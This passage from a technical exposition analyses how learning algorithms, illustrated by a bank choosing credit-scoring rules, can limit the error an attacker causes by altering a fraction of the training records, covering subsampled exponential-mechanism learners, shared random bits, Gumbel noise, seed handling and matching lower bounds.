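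The bank does not know the true percentiles, but it can estimate them from a random sample of incomes. A sample of k different incomes splits the income range into k + 1 intervals. All cut-offs in the same interval give the sampled incomes the same labels, so the bank can keep one cut-off per interval. The same idea works for other classes, because two rules that label a random sample of inputs identically probably agree on most other inputs too.

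### The full algorithm

The algorithm takes the budget η, the VC dimension d and a sample of n ≥ 1/η records.

1. Split the sample, in the order in which it arrives, into two halves, S₁ and S₂.
2. Draw k = √(d/(4η)) records at random from S₁, rounding k down. Keep their inputs, T, and ignore their labels.
3. For each way that rules in H can label T, keep one rule that labels T in that way. Call this finite list H_T.
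4. Compute the training error of each listed rule on S₂.
5. Draw one rule from H_T with the exponential mechanism, using t = √(log|H_T|/η).

Every rule on the list comes from H, so the learner is proper.

With a million records, 100 of them bad, and d = 10, k is 158. The bank uses 158 records to draw up the list and 500,000 to choose a rule from it. The subsampling learner of Gao and colleagues uses its small subsample to choose the rule as well.

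In the earlier example with a million equally common files, an ordinary learner trained on 10,000 random records wrongly approved the attacker almost 63% of the time. That class has d = 1, so the new algorithm draws only 50 records. If the attacker plants her 100 copies in the first half, the probability that at least one enters T is about 1%. Even then, the rule that approves her is one of 51 on the list, and all 51 have nearly the same training error on S₂. If the bank keeps "reject everybody" as the rule for the all-zeros labelling, her chance of approval is about 0.02%.

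### How good a small cover is

The best rule in H may not be close to any rule in the list. *Limits of Private Learning with Access to Public Data* (Alon, Bassily and Moran, 2019) bounds the resulting loss for a different purpose. Its learner has many sensitive examples and a few public ones, and uses the public inputs to build the list.

The construction fails only if two rules agree on all of T but disagree on more than a share ε of the distribution. For a single such pair, the probability that k random inputs all miss the disagreement is at most (1 − ε)^k, which is below e^(−εk). H may contain infinitely many pairs, so adding up these probabilities directly is hopeless. The standard way round this is to compare T with a second, imaginary sample of the same size. Only the labellings of 2k inputs then matter, and there are at most (2ek/d)^d of those, so there are at most (2ek/d)^(2d) pairs.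 The comparison weakens the exponent somewhat, and the result is

$$\Pr[H_T\text{ is not an }\varepsilon\text{-cover}]\le 2\left(\frac{2ek}{d}\right)^{2d}e^{-\varepsilon k/4}.$$

Chornomaz and colleagues set ε to (12d/k) log(2ek/d), which makes this probability tiny. They conclude that the smallest ε for which H_T is an ε-cover is on average at most

$$\frac{13d}{k}\log\frac{2ek}{d}.$$

Up to a logarithmic factor, a cover of quality ε therefore takes about d/ε inputs. A cruder argument would use T to estimate each pair of rules' disagreement rate to within ε, which takes about d/ε² inputs. The proof above needs fewer because it only has to rule out that T misses a large disagreement entirely. Similarly, a few hundred tosses are enough to notice that a coin with a 1% chance of heads sometimes lands on heads, but measuring a roughly fair coin's bias to within one percentage point takes thousands.

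The saving matters because each extra record in T raises the chance that T contains a poisoned one, which is of order kη for k records. If k had to be d/ε², the two losses would sum to about ε + dη/ε², which is at best of order (dη)^(1/3). Gao and colleagues' learner has this rate when labels are noisy, for the same reason. With k = d/ε, the sum is about ε + dη/ε, which is of order √(dη) at ε = √(dη). For d = 10 and η = 0.0001, the two rates are 0.1 and about 0.03, ignoring constants and logarithms.

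A much smaller cover is probably impossible in general. Alon and colleagues proved that private learning of cut-offs on the real line needs at least on the order of 1/ε public examples. In *Approximate Replicability in Learning*, Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye (2025) found a class that needs about d/ε public examples, even if they are labeled. Both results concern privacy or replication, so they do not settle the question for poisoning.

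### How long the list is

The exponential mechanism's error depends on the logarithm of the number of rules on the list. In principle, k inputs have 2^k labellings, which would make that logarithm proportional to k. The Sauer–Shelah lemma gives a far smaller bound for a class of VC dimension d:

$$|H_T|\le\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{k}{i}\le\left(\frac{ek}{d}\right)^d\quad\text{for }k\ge d.$$

One proof shows, by induction on the number of inputs, that any set F of labellings shatters at least |F| subsets of the inputs, counting the empty subset. F shatters a subset if it labels that subset in every possible way. Removing the last input splits F into F₀ and F₁, according to the label that input had. By the induction hypothesis, F₀ shatters at least |F₀| subsets of the remaining inputs and F₁ at least |F₁|. If both shatter the same subset, then F shatters that subset and also the subset with the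 last input added, so F shatters at least |F₀| + |F₁| = |F| subsets. No shattered subset has more than d members, so |F| is at most the number of subsets with d or fewer members, which is the sum above.

For d = 10 and k = 158, the simpler formula gives 2 × 10¹⁶ rules, compared with about 4 × 10⁴⁷ for 2^k. The natural logarithm of the smaller number is 37.6. It grows slowly with k, so a larger subsample does little harm in this respect.

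### Two places to attack

The attacker can try to get a changed record into T. If she puts all her changes in the first half, the chance that T contains at least one of them is at most k·ηn/(n/2) = 2kη. For the chosen k, this is √(dη), or about 0.03 in the example. The proof assumes the worst outcome whenever T contains a changed record. As with the earlier subsampling learners, the random choice of T must be secret.

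The list depends only on the inputs in T, so an attacker who can change labels but not files cannot affect it. A bank can also build the list from application files it has from a trusted source, even if it never learned whether those applicants repaid, and then no change to T can affect the list.

Her other option is to attack the final draw. If T is clean, H_T is the same with and without the attack, and the analysis for finite classes applies with log|H_T| in place of log m. If she puts all her changes in the second half, they make up a fraction 2η of its records.

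### The published bound

Adding up these errors, Chornomaz and colleagues state that for every distribution

$$\text{excess error}\le 36\sqrt{\eta d}\,\log\frac{e}{\eta d},$$

provided that d ≥ 1, η < 1/(4d) and n ≥ 1/η.

For d = 10 and η = 0.0001, the right side is 9.0, which is uninformative because a probability is never more than 1. The right side falls below 1 only when η is below about 0.0000004, or one bad record in 2.3 million. At η = 0.00000001 it is about 0.19, but the theorem then requires at least 100 million records, and the attacker can change only one record if there are exactly that many. The theorem shows how the error scales with d and η, but it gives no usable guarantee for a data set of ordinary size.

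The proof is also loose with constants. It bounds the attacker's chance of reaching T by kη, but she can double this by putting all her changes in the first half. It then takes her share of the second half to be 2η in one line and η in the next, and elsewhere it changes a factor of 9 to 5. The theorem still holds because the constant 36 is more than large enough to cover these errors. The table shows each term for d = 10, recomputed from the published lemmas with the doubled budget.

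| Source of error | η = 0.0001, n = 1 million | η = 0.00000001, n = 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| No close substitute on the list | 3.66 | 0.0745 |
| Random draw from the list | 0.06 | 0.0009 |
| Training error differs from population error | 0.04 | 0.0052 |
| Poisoned record in T | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| Attack on the final draw | 0.49 | 0.0073 |
| Total | 4.28 | 0.088 |
| Published bound | 9.0 | 0.19 |

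Most of the total comes from the cover, and very little from the attacker's access to T. The published k is therefore too small for these constants. In the right-hand column, increasing the subsample size from 15,811 to about 280,000 would reduce the total to about 0.027.

### A tighter calculation for linear rules

A bank that uses linear scoring rules can get a much better guarantee by changing two steps. The following is a direct calculation, not a published theorem.

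The first change is to draw T from the whole sample and score the listed rules on all the other records, which keeps the attacker's share close to η both in T and in the remaining records. Dagan and Feldman's learner for stable predictions also lists labellings of a random subsample and then applies the exponential mechanism, and it doesn't split the sample in half either.

The second change is for the bank to keep, for each labelling, the rule that a support vector machine finds. The published algorithm allows an arbitrary rule, so its analysis has to cover the worst choice. Let h* be the best rule in H. One of the labellings of T is the one that h* gives, and for this labelling the machine finds the same rule as it would from k clean records labelled by h*. By the bound that Bousquet and colleagues recall, this rule disagrees with h* on an expected share of at most d/(k + 1) of applicants,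 which removes the factor of 13 and the logarithm.

With the odds argument from the previous section for the final draw, the excess error for a large sample is at most about

$$\frac{d}{k+1}+k\eta+\frac{\log|H_T|}{t}+\frac{t\eta}{2}.$$

At k = √(d/η) and the best t, this is roughly

$$\sqrt{d\eta}\left(2+\sqrt{\log\frac{e^2}{d\eta}}\right).$$

For d = 10 and η = 0.0001, the bound is 0.16, slightly better than the 0.21 that comes from counting 32-bit weights. If the best linear rule errs on 20% of applicants, the bound guarantees that the attacker cannot raise the learner's error above about 36%, though that is still a large increase.

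### The cost of listing every labelling

The bank still has to score every rule on the list. The next table gives the list's length for the modified algorithm at η = 0.0001, calculated from the sum in the Sauer–Shelah lemma. The first row is for income cut-offs, where the bank keeps the highest cut-off that fits each labelling. The other rows are for linear rules on d − 1 features.

| d | Subsample size k | Rules to score, at most | Bound on excess error | Published bound |
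|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 101 | 0.05 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 141 | 10,012 | 0.07 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 173 | 860,000 | 0.09 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 223 | 4.5 billion | 0.11 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 316 | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.16 | 9.0 |

With a million records, an ordinary computer can handle the first three rows, but d = 5 needs a much more powerful one. At d = 10 the bank would have to make about 2 × 10²⁴ predictions to train one scoring rule. Dagan and Feldman point out that merging labellings that nearly agree on T can shorten such a list, but its length remains exponential in d.

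Some classes, such as income cut-offs, have a shortcut. The bank can sort the records by income and move the cut-off up past one record at a time. Each step changes the number of training errors by one, so a single pass gives the training error of every cut-off. The bank can do the same when a rule may use any one of 20 features, by sorting once for each feature. With k = 100, the list then has at most 2,000 rules.

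No such shortcut is likely for linear rules on many features. An efficient learner with an excess error of order √(dη), up to logarithms, would also learn efficiently from unpoisoned data with noisy labels, because at η = 1/n its excess error would shrink to zero as n grows. Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, proved that no such learner exists, proper or improper, if certain lattice problems are hard. Even when the inputs are Gaussian, getting within ε of OPT takes time that grows as a power of the dimension, with an exponent of nearly 1/ε². *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) gives further hardness results for Gaussian inputs when the boundary must pass through the origin, under a strong form of the assumption that Learning With Errors is hard.

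Efficient algorithms exist for learning against attackers who do not know the test input. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) handles linear rules on yes-or-no features when the clean inputs are uniformly distributed and the attacker replaces a share η of the examples. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) achieves an error of η + ε using any routine that finds the rule with the fewest training errors. Neither result protects a particular applicant, because each bounds only the overall error after a single attack.

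The most promising substitute for the exponential list comes from private learning. *Oracle-Efficient Differentially Private Learning with Public Data* (Block, Bun and colleagues, 2024) describes a method designed to avoid this list. For classification, the method adds random noise to each rule's count of training errors by randomly rewarding or penalizing the labels the rule gives to a set of public inputs. It then calls an ordinary training routine to find the rule with the lowest noisy count, and outputs any rule in H that agrees with that one on the public inputs. This takes two calls to the routine, however many labellings there are.

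A bank could use trusted application files as the public inputs, and group privacy would then give it some protection against poisoning. The method needs private data that grows with d², while the exponential mechanism needs an amount proportional to d, so the error under attack would probably be larger than √(dη). Block and colleagues did not study poisoning or work out this error. They do address the problem that training routines for noisy labels are heuristics and sometimes fail to find the best rule. An existing conversion preserves the strictest form of their privacy guarantee when that happens, with a small loss of accuracy. A defence against poisoning would need the same property, since an attacker might choose her records to make the routine fail.

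## When the attacker can see the random bits

Chornomaz and colleagues proved that any guarantee a learner achieves with hidden random bits can also be achieved by another learner whose bits the attacker sees. This is surprising because once an attacker knows a learner's random bits, the learner is a fixed function of its training data, and the attacker can defeat any fixed function in the coin game.

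There is no contradiction because the attacker must pick the distribution before the learner draws the bits. For each value of the bits, the learner is a fixed function that fails on some distribution, but the attacker needs a single distribution on which it fails for most values. Whether such a distribution exists depends on the learner.

When the learner takes the majority of 263 random tosses, the tipping point is a bias of 1/2 whichever tosses it picks, so that one bias suits the attacker for every choice. With a random threshold, the tipping point changes with each draw, so no single bias is close to most of the tipping points.

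### One random number for every sample

The conversion works for any learner. Write a_S(x) for the probability that the original learner, trained on S, predicts 1 at x. The new learner draws one number r uniformly from [0, 1] and uses it for every input, whatever sample it receives:

$$\text{predict 1 at } x \text{ if } r\le a_S(x),\text{ and 0 otherwise.}$$

On any one sample, the new learner predicts 1 with the same probability as the original. It differs only in how its predictions on different samples are related.

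To see why this is enough, fix a clean sample S and a test example (x, y) with y = 1. After an attack, the new learner errs exactly when r is above a_{S′}(x). The attacker's best choice is the sample S′ within her budget that makes a_{S′}(x) smallest. If that sample does not cause an error, no other sample will. This is true for every r, so seeing r does not change her choice. She succeeds with probability

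$$1-\min_{S'\in B_\eta(S)}a_{S'}(x),$$

and an attacker who cannot see the bits achieves the same against the original learner. If y = 0, she picks the sample with the largest a_{S′}(x), and the argument is the same. (If no sample attains the minimum, some come arbitrarily close to it, which gives the same probability.) Averaging over S and (x, y) shows that the new learner's public loss equals the original learner's private loss. Chornomaz and colleagues state the result as an inequality, but their proof gives equality.

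Suppose the attacker can leave the bank's records S alone or change them to S′ or S″. The original learner approves a certain applicant with probability 0.70 after training on S, 0.62 on S′ and 0.75 on S″. The converted learner then decides as follows.

| r | Trained on S | Trained on S′ | Trained on S″ |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.62 | approve | approve | approve |
| 0.62 to 0.70 | approve | reject | approve |
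| 0.70 to 0.75 | reject | reject | approve |
| above 0.75 | reject | reject | reject |

If the applicant would repay, the attacker wants a rejection. S′ leads to a rejection whenever any of the three samples does, so she can choose S′ without looking at r. She succeeds with probability 0.38.

A different use of r would be much worse. Suppose the learner treats S and S′ as before, but on S″ it approves when r is above 0.25. It still approves on S″ with probability 0.75, so the private loss is still 0.38. But an attacker who sees r can use S″ when r is at most 0.25 and S′ when r is above 0.62, so she succeeds with probability 0.63.

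Seeing r does help an attacker who wants any change to the decision. In the table, S′ changes the decision with probability 0.08 and S″ with probability 0.05. If she sees r, she can pick whichever works, raising the probability to 0.13. An attacker who wants an error doesn't benefit from this choice, because the true label determines which way she must change the decision.

The conversion also explains how Chornomaz and colleagues bounded the prediction stability λ for a finite class. With a shared r, the learners trained on S and S′ predict different labels at x only if r falls between a_S(x) and a_{S′}(x). This happens with probability |a_S(x) − a_{S′}(x)|, and no other way of sharing random bits makes the predictions differ less often.

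When the conversion is applied to the majority vote, the learner computes the probability that 263 random tosses would have a majority of ones, given the share of ones in the whole sample, and compares it with r. This is equivalent to comparing the share with a random threshold that has a bell-shaped distribution centred on 1/2 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. The learner no longer chooses a set of tosses that the attacker could rewrite.

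### Computing the probability

The new learner needs the value of a_S(x). For a finite class and the exponential mechanism, the bank can calculate it by adding up the weights of the rules that predict 1 at x. Chornomaz and colleagues also say that the conversion is efficient given black-box access to the original learner. This follows directly if the black box returns the probability a_S(x) itself, which is how Hanneke and colleagues model randomized learners in one of their proofs.

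If the black box returns only one prediction per run, the bank has to estimate a_S(x) from many runs, each of which uses random bits. Suppose the bank runs the subsampled majority 1,000 times on a million tosses of a fair coin, and the attacker can see all the random choices and change 3,800 tosses. About 500 runs have a majority of ones, and reversing each one takes about seven changes on average. The attacker can therefore use about 3,500 changes to make every run predict 0, which lowers the estimate from 0.5 to 0. The theorem's guarantee applies to the exact probability and may not hold for an estimate from runs whose random bits the attacker can see.

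### Why the converted rule can fall outside the class

For a fixed r, the converted learner approves every applicant whose a_S(x) is at least r. This set of applicants may not match any rule in H. For example, suppose the original learner draws one of the three earlier interval rules with equal probability. One approves incomes from 0 to 2, another from 4 to 6, and the third from 0 to 6. Then a_S(x) is 2/3 for incomes from 0 to 2 and from 4 to 6, and 1/3 in the gap between them. If r is between 1/3 and 2/3, the converted learner approves people on either side of the gap but rejects those in it, which no interval rule can do.

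Chornomaz and colleagues state that a proper learner achieves their main upper bound, and that the bound also holds when the attacker sees the random bits. Both statements are correct, but they are about different learners. The proper learner's guarantee requires the bits to be private, and the learner whose guarantee holds with public bits can be improper.

Gao and colleagues also used improper learning to handle attackers who can see the random bits. They compare this with research on attacks that alter the test input, where improper learning had succeeded too.

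The conflict does not arise for income cut-offs. Every cut-off rule that approves one income also approves all higher ones, so a_S(x) never falls as income rises. The converted learner therefore approves everyone above some income, which is a cut-off the original learner could have drawn. The same holds for any class where, given any two rules, one approves everyone the other approves.

### Gumbel noise keeps the rule in the class

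For any finite class, the bank can have a proper learner and visible bits at the same time. The poisoning guarantee below is a direct calculation, not a published theorem. It uses the Gumbel noise that an earlier section introduced as a way to draw from the exponential mechanism. The bank draws one independent noise value G_h for each rule and keeps the same values whatever sample it receives. It then outputs the rule with the highest noisy score,

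$$-tL_S(h)+G_h.$$

The noise value belongs to the rule, not to its place in a list, because an attacker might be able to reorder a list.

Each rule still wins with probability proportional to its weight w_h = e^(−tL_S(h)). *Parallel Sampling via Counting* (2024) derives this from exponential waiting times. The quantity e^(−G_h) is distributed like the waiting time for an event that happens on average once per unit of time. Dividing it by w_h gives the waiting time for an event with rate w_h, and the rule with the highest noisy score has the shortest wait. Among independent events like these, each comes first with probability proportional to its rate. *ExpBoN* (2026), a paper on choosing among a language model's candidate answers, proves the same identity by integrating the Gumbel density.

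How far ahead is the winner? A rule leads by more than c exactly when it would still win after losing c from its score, which multiplies its weight by e^(−c). With W for the sum of all the weights,

$$\Pr[h\text{ leads by more than }c]=\frac{e^{-c}w_h}{e^{-c}w_h+W-w_h}\ge e^{-c}\,\frac{w_h}{W}.$$

Adding this up over all the rules shows that the winner leads by more than c with probability at least e^(−c).

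An attack within the budget changes each training error by at most η, so it changes the difference between two scores by at most 2tη. If the winner leads by more than 2tη, it still wins after any such attack. A lead this large occurs with probability at least e^(−2tη), which is about 95% for the bank with 1,000 rules, 100 bad records in a million and t = 263. In those draws, no set of 100 replacements changes the chosen rule, even if the attacker can see all 1,000 noise values. This protects every applicant at once, whereas the earlier guarantees are averages over applicants.

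For a single applicant, a closer look gives a better bound. Divide the rules into those that are right about her and those that are wrong, with total weights W_right and W_wrong. The attacker can at most raise the scores of the wrong rules by tη and lower those of the right rules by tη. The highest noisy score in a group behaves like the score of a single rule with the group's total weight, because the rates of the waiting times add up. So

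$$\Pr[\text{some attack succeeds}]\le\frac{e^{2t\eta}W_{\text{wrong}}}{e^{2t\eta}W_{\text{wrong}}+W_{\text{right}}}.$$

This is the odds bound from the section on finite classes, where the attacker could not see the random bits. The attack therefore adds at most tη/2 to the probability of an error, or about 1.3 percentage points for the bank. The bound √(2η log m) on the excess error, which is 0.037 here before the sampling term, still holds, as do the smaller bounds for low OPT.

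The calculation shows only that the known upper bounds cover both kinds of attacker. The true losses may still differ, because an attacker who sees the noise can promote whichever wrong rule drew a high value, while one who cannot see it has to guess which rule that is.

### Earlier uses of shared noise

*Free Gap Estimates from the Exponential Mechanism, Sparse Vector, Noisy Max* (Ding et al., 2020) derives the exact distribution of the lead and proves that an algorithm can publish the lead without weakening its privacy guarantee. Given which rule won, the lead has a logistic distribution restricted to positive values. The bound e^(−c) follows from the paper's formula for this distribution.

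The bank can also compute the lead from its own training run. If the lead is g, changing fewer than gn/(2t) records cannot alter the rule. In at least half of all draws, g is above 0.69, so this guarantee covers 1,318 records at t = 263.

*Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) gives an exact formula for how often shared noise produces the same result for two different distributions. This formula would be enough if the attacker had to fix her poisoned sample before seeing the noise, but an attacker who sees the noise first can choose among a huge number of samples.

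*Parallel Sampling via Counting* covers that case, although its purpose is to speed up sampling on parallel computers. It bounds the probability that any of the distributions leads to a different result. The proof also works for weights that do not add up to 1. Applying it to the weights w_h gives the bound 1 − e^(−2tη), the same as the argument from the winner's lead.

The paper also describes an older method with the same general bound. In the bank's case, the method would draw a long public list of pairs, each containing a random rule and a random number between 0 and 1, and output the first rule whose selection probability is at least the number paired with it. This learner is also proper, and with 1,000 rules it would go through 1,000 pairs on average.

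### Why infinite classes are harder

Shared noise protects only the choice from a list. For an infinite class, the published learner builds that list from a small random subsample, and an attacker who sees which records it picked can replace them. With d = 10 and η = 0.0001, the subsample has 158 records. If the full sample has a million records, she can replace 100 of those 158, and from about 1.6 million she can replace them all. More data makes this worse because her budget grows with the sample while the subsample stays the same size.

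With income cut-offs, the subsample has 50 records, so an attacker who can change 100 of a million records can replace all 50 incomes with zero. If every real applicant earns more than zero, the list may then contain only "approve everybody" and "reject everybody". Suppose half the applicants repay and a cut-off at the median income separates them perfectly from the rest. Each listed rule is then wrong half the time, and so is the learner, although OPT is zero.

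The conversion theorem still applies to infinite classes if the bank converts the whole learner, including its choice of subsample. The probability a_S(x) is then an average over every subsample the learner could have picked, so the attacker has no single subsample to replace. The published rate of √(dη), up to logarithmic factors, therefore holds with visible bits for every class of finite VC dimension. For cut-offs, the converted learner is also proper.

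The average is infeasible to compute in practice, because with d = 10 and a million records there are about 10⁶²⁰ possible subsamples. Estimating it from runs the attacker can see brings back the problem with black boxes. It also appears to be open whether a proper learner can reach this rate for infinite classes in general against an attacker who sees the random bits.

The bank can also avoid this problem by building the list from trusted application files, as in the previous section, provided that the files come from the same population as the training data. With 1,000 trusted incomes, the list contains 1,001 cut-offs. If the bank chooses among them with shared Gumbel noise, a direct calculation for a large training sample bounds the excess error by about 0.038. The resulting rule is a cut-off, and the bank can publish all the random bits.

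### Handling the seed in practice

How carefully the bank must guard its seed depends on the learner. If the learner trains on a random subsample, the bank must keep the seed private until the data are final. A later leak doesn't harm the finished model, because the attacker can no longer change the training data, but the bank must not reuse the seed. If the learner uses a random threshold or shared Gumbel noise, the bank can publish the seed before collecting any data, as long as the seed doesn't influence who applies. An auditor can then repeat the training and check that it produces the same rule.

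A visible seed still has to be random. In the example with 1,000 rules, up to 5% of seeds produce a winner that 100 replacements could displace. An employee who tries 100 seeds has up to a 99% chance of finding such a seed and could then choose it. The bank can prevent this by taking the seed from a source nobody controls, such as a public lottery on a date the bank has announced in advance.

Using one r for all applicants raises another problem. At t = 263, the attacker can move an applicant's approval probability a_S(x) by at most 0.013. If r is 0.40, she can change the decision only for applicants with a_S(x) between about 0.387 and 0.413. The guarantee averages over r and over applicants, so it does not cover someone who learns r and adjusts her own file to land in this range.

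The bank could instead draw a fresh r for each application after it arrives. This requires no retraining, but the bank would no longer have a single rule, so two people with identical files might get different decisions. Applicants could also improve their chances by reapplying. Someone whose approval probability is 5% has a 64% chance of at least one approval in 20 attempts. The bank could prevent this by drawing r once per person and keeping it when she reapplies.

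Retraining with the same seed is safe only while the population stays independent of the seed. A reused threshold is a danger if an attacker learns it, but also if ordinary people learn from the bank's decisions whether to apply, because the repayment rate among applicants may then drift towards the threshold.

Drawing a fresh seed for each retraining means the attacker must again act before the seed is drawn, but it also gives her another chance each time. If the bank retrains monthly, her chance of displacing the winning rule at least once in a year is up to 47%, compared with 5% for a single draw, and one success is enough if she needs only one loan. It therefore seems sensible to change the seed when applicants may have had time to react to it, rather than at every retraining.

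## The error that no learner can avoid

The learners that cope with noisy labels have an excess error of order √η for a single coin and, up to logarithmic factors, √(dη) for a class of VC dimension d. Chornomaz and colleagues also proved that for any learner, randomized or not, an attacker can choose a distribution on which the excess error is at least of order √(dη).

### A prediction that has to change somewhere

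The proof starts with the coin game. Let α(p) again be the probability that the learner predicts 1 after n clean tosses of a coin with bias p, now taken over both the tosses and the learner's random bits.

It helps to give the attacker a slightly different power. Instead of changing tosses, she may shift the coin's bias by up to η after she has seen the test label and before the learner gets its sample. If the label is 1, she lowers the bias to p − η, and if it is 0, she raises it to p + η. The learner then errs with probability

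$$p\,\big(1-\alpha(p-\eta)\big)+(1-p)\,\alpha(p+\eta).$$

At p = 1/2, this is 1/2 plus half the amount by which α rises between p − η and p + η. OPT is 1/2 there, so half the rise is the excess error. For any other p, subtracting OPT leaves half the rise plus a term that is never negative. So for every p,

$$\text{excess}\ge\frac{\alpha(p+\eta)-\alpha(p-\eta)}{2}.$$

A learner could avoid this loss by keeping α flat, but then it would predict much the same for every coin and do badly even without an attack. Suppose η = 0.0025, so that √η = 0.05, and consider coins with biases 0.45 and 0.55. At 0.55, predicting 0 instead of 1 raises the probability of error by 0.1. If the learner's clean excess is at most 0.025, it must predict 1 at least three quarters of the time at 0.55 and, by symmetry, at most a quarter of the time at 0.45. So α rises by at least 1/2 between these biases. If we divide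 the interval into 20 pieces of width 2η = 0.005, α must rise by at least 0.025 on at least one of them, and a coin whose bias is the midpoint of that piece gives an excess of at least 0.0125.

The same argument works for any small η. Either the learner has a clean excess above √η/2 at one of the two ends, or the attacker can force an excess of about √η/4 somewhere in between. (In their informal overview, Chornomaz and colleagues assume only that the clean excess is at most √η. That is not quite enough, because α could then stay at 1/2 throughout. Their formal proof does not use this assumption.)

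For a deterministic learner with a large sample, nearly the whole climb happens within one piece, which is the tipping point from the coin game. A random threshold spreads the climb evenly. The lower bound limits how much this can help, because spreading the climb over a wider interval worsens predictions on clean data.

### Why shifting the bias is enough

The real attacker can change only the tosses, but she can imitate a shift in the bias with the disguise from the coin game. To lower the bias from p to p − η, she changes each 1 to a 0 with probability η/p.

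This takes a random number of changes that averages ηn, which is her limit, so she would exceed it about half the time. Chornomaz and colleagues therefore have her shift the bias by only η/2. The number of changes she needs then exceeds ηn with probability at most e^(−ηn/6), which is less than one in ten million when she is allowed 100 changes. Halving the shift weakens the bound by a factor of √2.

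The real attacker can do almost everything the shifting attacker can, so any error the shifting attacker can force is also a lower bound for the original game. The shifting attacker never sees the learner's random bits, so the bound holds for both private and public randomness.

### Biases that are hard for every learner

The argument so far finds a hard bias for each learner separately. For more than one coin, the proof needs a single distribution over biases that is hard for all learners. Chornomaz and colleagues draw the bias half the time from an evenly spaced grid around 1/2, where the attacker shifts it, and half the time from two points just outside the grid, where she leaves it alone. A learner does badly on the grid if its α climbs across the grid, and at the two outer points if its α stays flat. They give √η/16 as a lower bound on the average excess. One line in their calculation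 of this constant does not hold as printed, but the following construction gives a larger constant, so their theorem stands.

This construction is a direct calculation, not a published theorem. Let η = 1/(2N) for some whole number N. Write 0 or 1 on each of N tickets by tossing a fair coin for each, and let the bias p be the share of tickets marked 1. Picking a ticket at random and reading it then produces a label that is 1 with probability p. Let the test label y come from a ticket picked this way, and let K be the number of 1s on the other N − 1 tickets, so that

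$$p=\frac{K+y}{N}.$$

If y is 1, the attacker lowers the bias by 1/(2N), and if y is 0, she raises it by 1/(2N). In both cases the shifted bias is

$$\frac{K+\tfrac12}{N},$$

which depends only on the other tickets. The marks on those tickets are independent of y, so the learner's data contain no information about y at all. Since y is the result of a fair toss, every learner errs with probability exactly 1/2.

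The best rule in H errs with probability min(p, 1 − p), which is 1/2 minus the distance from p to 1/2. The average excess is therefore the average distance from p to 1/2. For N fair tosses, this is close to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi N}}=\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\pi}}.$$

With N = 200, η is 0.0025 and the average excess is 0.028, more than twice the excess from the argument with 20 pieces. At least one of the N + 1 possible biases must have an excess of 0.028 or more.

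For large samples, the attacker who changes tosses can shift the bias by nearly the full η, because the number of changes she needs is rarely far from its average. The resulting lower bound equals the error of the best bell-shaped random threshold, about √(η/π) for small η. So for one coin and a large sample, the smallest possible excess is known, including its constant.

### From one coin to d

Suppose the bank's applicants have d different files, all equally common, and the rules in H can label these files in every possible way. Applicants with file i repay with probability pᵢ. Predicting whether a random applicant will repay is then equivalent to predicting the toss of a coin picked at random from d coins.

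The attacker knows which file the test applicant has. Only about n/d records show that file, and she can make all ηn of her changes to them, so she can change a fraction dη of those records. Substituting dη for η in the bound for one coin gives an excess of about √(dη/π).

This step can fail if the biases of different coins are related. If all d repayment rates were the same, for instance, the learner could pool the records from all the files. The attacker's changes would then make up only a share η of the data again, and the excess could be as low as √(η/π). The attacker chooses all the biases before anyone draws the sample, so a careless choice can leave a pattern in the other files that reveals the target's bias.

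Chornomaz and colleagues prevent this by drawing each bias independently from the hard distribution. In the ticket version, every file has its own set of N = 1/(2dη) tickets. The other files' records then depend on tickets unrelated to the target, and the target file's records depend only on the tickets that did not produce y. Averaged over the random biases, the learner still errs half the time, so there is some fixed list of d biases for which it errs at least that often.

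Their published theorem holds for every learner whose class has VC dimension d, provided that

$$\eta<\frac1d\quad\text{and}\quad n\ge\frac{6}{\eta}\log\frac{64}{\sqrt{d\eta}}.$$

Under these conditions, there is a distribution on which the excess error is at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{d\eta}}{36}.$$

For d = 10 and η = 0.0001, the condition on n requires about 457,000 records, so a million are enough. The bound is then 0.0009. The ticket construction gives 0.018 for very large samples and about 0.014 for a million records, because the attacker has to hold back some of her 100 changes. With clean labels, the lower bound of Hanneke and colleagues was of order dη, which is 0.001 here, ignoring constants. The attacker there had to overwrite every record of a rare file, but with noisy labels she only has to shift a nearly even balance of labels.

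For smaller samples, Chornomaz and colleagues note that the √(d/n) excess of ordinary learning is already at least √(dη), up to logarithms.

### The remaining gap

The published upper bound is 36√(ηd)·log(e/(ηd)), so the two published bounds differ by a factor of 1,296 times a logarithm. At d = 10 and η = 0.0001, the upper bound is about 10,000 times the lower one. Most of this gap comes from loose constants. The direct calculation for linear rules gave an upper bound of 0.16, compared with 0.018 from the ticket construction. That is a ratio of about nine, and it is about the same for every value of d in the earlier table.

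No one knows whether any learner can remove the logarithm for every class. Distributions like those in the lower bound cannot settle this. If the population has only d equally common files, the bank can run a separate random threshold for each, tuned to a budget of dη. A direct calculation then gives an excess of about √(dη/π) for large samples, with no logarithm. The logarithm enters for classes with many more inputs than d, because the learner has to list rules and choose among them. A lower bound that includes the logarithm would need distributions that make this search hard.

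### When the best rule rarely errs

In the ticket construction, OPT is just under 1/2, which is far noisier than lending data. A variation shows what happens at a lower OPT. Let a share q of applicants have one of d uncertain files, and let everyone else have one common file whose owners always repay. OPT is then about q/2. The attacker's share of the records that show the target file rises to dη/q, but the extra errors affect only a share q of the population. By direct calculation, the overall excess is about

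$$q\sqrt{\frac{d\eta}{\pi q}}=\sqrt{\frac{q\,d\eta}{\pi}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\cdot\mathrm{OPT}\cdot d\eta}{\pi}},$$

as long as dη/q is small.

For a finite class of m rules, the exponential mechanism with a well-chosen t had an excess of order √(OPT·η log m) + η log m. A class with exactly one rule for each possible labeling of d files has 2^d rules, so log m is about 0.7d. For such classes, the two bounds agree up to a constant factor, apart from the sampling error.

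In the earlier example with two files, the attacker could change 1.9% of the uncertain file's records, and a random threshold added at most 0.02 to the bank's overall error. The lower bound for that file is √(0.019/π), or 0.078, which comes to 0.016 overall because 20% of applicants have the file. If the bank does not know the repayment rate in advance, no method can guarantee much less added error than the random threshold does.

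### More data does not help

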